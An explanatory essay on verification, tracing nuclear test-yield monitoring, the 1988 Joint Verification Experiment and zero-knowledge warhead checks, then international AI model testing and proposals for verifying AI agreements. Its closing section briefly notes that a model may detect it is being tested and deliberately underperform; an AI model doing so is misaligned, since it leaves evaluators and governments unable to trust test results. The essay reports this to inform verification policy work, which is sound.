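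American analysts knew they had to correct for this. But van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that in 1977 an Air Force review panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. The smaller correction made legal tests look like violations. The formula's constants were classified, so outsiders could not easily see how much the accusations depended on them.

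Officials also exaggerated the uncertainty. American estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, but Defense Department witnesses spoke as if a test measured at 150 could easily have been 300. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, adds that two such tests had only a 1 in 1,600 chance of both looking legal, so repeated cheating would have been very risky.

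### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to measure one nuclear explosion at each other's test site. The Reagan administration favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened indicated the yield. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

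CORRTEX let each side measure the other's explosion without learning much about the bomb. Weapons scientists normally measured yields more directly, from the radioactive products of the explosion, but those products can also reveal how a bomb works. Los Alamos supplied the bomb for the Nevada test on 17 August. Siegfried Hecker, then the laboratory's director, recalls in Phippen (2020), *Doomed to Cooperate*, that a 200-kiloton explosion would have been embarrassing, but a failure in front of the Soviets would have been worse.

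The result was awkward for supporters of CORRTEX. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140, within the limit. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* gives a seismic estimate of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test on 14 September, very close to the on-site measurements.

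Van der Vink and Paine, who favour a complete ban, argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX partly to delay one. The method needs a cable next to the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test. A former Defense Department official said that some in the government welcomed such limitations, because time spent on CORRTEX would hold off demands for a complete ban. Even so, the experiment helped produce verification rules that both governments accepted, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. It also gave the two countries' weapons scientists their first chance to work together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

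### Work with Russian laboratories

That acquaintance became useful when the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials feared that someone would steal nuclear material or that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge. In February 1992 the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another. Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* describes how the scientists began with basic research, such as the physics of extreme magnetic fields, and moved on to guarding nuclear material once they trusted each other. Later they worked on ways to verify that a country had dismantled its warheads.

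Both governments were nervous. Russian officials worried that the Americans would learn too much, and the U.S. government initially rejected much of what Hecker proposed. The scientists shared research results and methods of protecting material, but not weapon designs. A separate agreement covered the safety and security of warheads, and *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) collects participants' memories of how it began.

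Hecker (2023) writes in *Epilogue* that nobody stole a weapon and very little material or knowledge leaked, so none of the West's worst fears came true. Hecker led much of this work and is not a neutral judge of it, and he also credits the patriotism of Russian scientists who endured terrible pay. But the work probably helped, because it gave the people who guarded the material better equipment and methods. After Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, both governments stopped authorising meetings between weapons scientists, and the programme could not continue without political approval, even though some of the scientists had been friends for more than 20 years.

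### How to check a secret object

An agreement to dismantle warheads is harder to verify than a test ban, because inspectors must confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner cannot let them see how it works. One solution is an information barrier, a layer of electronics or software between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures the object in detail, and the barrier shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure.

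The inspector then has to trust the barrier. A dishonest owner might rig it to show green every time, but an owner who let the inspector take it apart might worry about hidden devices that record secrets. The two sides also have to choose what to measure. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* distinguishes checking a few agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, from comparing the object with a template, a warhead already known to be genuine. An owner who knows the minimum mass also knows how much plutonium could be removed unnoticed. A template makes it harder to remove plutonium unnoticed, but the comparison involves more secrets.

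The same three scientists published a fuller scheme in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge protocol proves a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their version, neutrons pass through the warhead and leave an image on a grid of detectors. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the opposite of the expected image, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total.

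Suppose there are only three detectors and the agreed total is 5,000. Ignoring random variation, the counts might look like this:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead (secret) | 1,200 | 300 | 2,600 |
| Owner's preload (secret) | 3,800 | 4,700 | 2,400 |
| Total the inspector sees | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fake with less plutonium in the middle | 1,200 | 900 | 2,600 |
| Total the inspector sees | 5,000 | 5,600 | 5,000 |

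The genuine warhead produces a flat image, which the inspector could have predicted without measuring anything. The fake lets more neutrons through its centre. A count of 5,000 typically varies randomly by about 71, its square root, so an excess of 600 is far too large to be chance.

The preloads have to vary randomly too. If the left detector always started at exactly 3,800, only the 1,200 neutrons from the warhead would vary, typically by about 35. An inspector who saw many totals could measure this spread and work out the secret number.

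A dishonest owner could prepare one set of detectors to match the genuine warhead and another to match the fake. To guard against this, the inspector decides at random which set to use on which object. The owner has a 50% chance of guessing right once but only about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of guessing right five times in a row. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) later showed experimentally that such a system can confirm that two objects match without revealing their shape or composition.

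*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Sandia scientists Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, identifies two serious weaknesses in the method. First, it proves only that objects are identical, so if the template were an empty container, a row of empty containers would pass. Second, it protects the secret only when the match succeeds. In the example, the inspector learns something about the difference between the objects from the figure of 5,600. If the neutron source failed completely, the inspector would see the entire preload and could calculate the warhead's image from it.

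*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests that inspectors might obtain a genuine template by choosing a warhead at random from a missile base without warning. A country is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on. Chinese researchers are also interested in this work, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) cites a recent study at the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on it with deep learning.

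### What governments share about AI

AI institutes already test models together, mostly with unclassified questions. The United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

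For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and use of several languages. A second exercise covered ten languages and found that safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English. In July 2025 members tested whether AI agents leaked private data, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The exercises were mainly meant to find a common method. Without one, two countries can run the same test with different settings and get different scores, much as American and Soviet seismologists estimated different yields.

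The allied security agencies have been more open about protecting AI than about testing it. In 2024 the NSA's AI centre published advice on deploying AI systems securely with its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. These five countries have shared intelligence for decades and could exchange classified test results too, but the public might not know. American law restricts the sharing of nuclear results that contain Restricted Data, even with allies. Britain can exchange some nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 agreement, but Kenya and Singapore have no such agreement.

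China is not a member of the network. Its first official talks with the United States on AI risks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step involved testing a model. In July 2026 the American and British institutes reported on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but they did not test it jointly with China. That October, the press reported discussions between Washington and Beijing about visits to nuclear sites, which suggest that some technical cooperation is possible even between rivals.

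### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a country trains its largest models. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would keep the training data and intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. This would let them check the training without watching all of it, as long as they knew where the chips were.

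Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify AI agreements in 2025, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They want several used at once so that a failure in one does not ruin the agreement. They warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies. Seismology took about a decade to reach the standard American officials wanted, and AI negotiators might not have that long.

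Tobin South and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to verify a model's test score while keeping its weights secret. The proof takes far more computing than running the model, so the method is hard to use on the largest models. It also protects the weights more than the test questions, which an intelligence agency would want to hide. One alternative is a sealed computer that neither side controls alone. The company loads the model, the agency loads the questions, and the machine releases only the score.

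Even an accurately reported score can come from a bad test, so partners could check the test itself with something like the Joint Verification Experiment. Suppose Britain trained five versions of an open-weight model to have different levels of hacking skill and gave them to the NSA without labels. The NSA would rank them using its secret questions and return only the ranking. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so a guess would have a 1 in 120 chance of being right. A correct ranking would show that the NSA's questions measured something real, though it would not prove that the NSA was honest about other models.

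### Whether partners would trust an intelligence agency

Close allies would probably trust the NSA's results, at least for cyber skills, because they already rely on its intelligence and can compare its findings with their own. Other governments have good reasons to hesitate, because the NSA spies on many of them and is suspected of planting a weakness in an encryption standard. Even an accurate warning about a Chinese model could also help American companies sell theirs.

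Other governments might find it easier to trust a civilian institute, even one that had help from security experts. France's INESIA, which represents the country in the international network of AI safety institutes, sits under a defence and security secretariat, so other members evidently accept some connection with security institutions. The most practical arrangement is probably for civilian institutes to run the joint tests and security agencies to help design them.

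Foreign testers also need access to the best closed models, which belong mainly to American companies. A partner that lost access, as foreign users of two Anthropic models did in June 2026, would have to accept American test results or have none.

### Why AI is harder to verify

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and no government can prevent that entirely. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so satellites can help find them, but a data centre running an ordinary cloud service looks much the same from above. Inspectors could count chips, though a developer might spread the training over several sites or find a method that needs fewer chips.

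Inspectors also cannot confirm that a country has given up a model by watching it delete a copy. A warhead dismantled under inspection is gone, but another copy of a deleted model may remain on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket. Comparing two models is easier than comparing two warheads, because a standard program can turn each file into a short fingerprint and show at once whether the files are identical. But changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different fingerprint and may leave the model just as dangerous.

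Unlike a warhead, a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Its abilities can also change after the test if someone gives it better tools or more training. An agreement that relied on one inspection before release would therefore miss a great deal. Rules about very large training runs, or about which models companies offer to the public, would be easier to check than a promise that no dangerous model exists anywhere.
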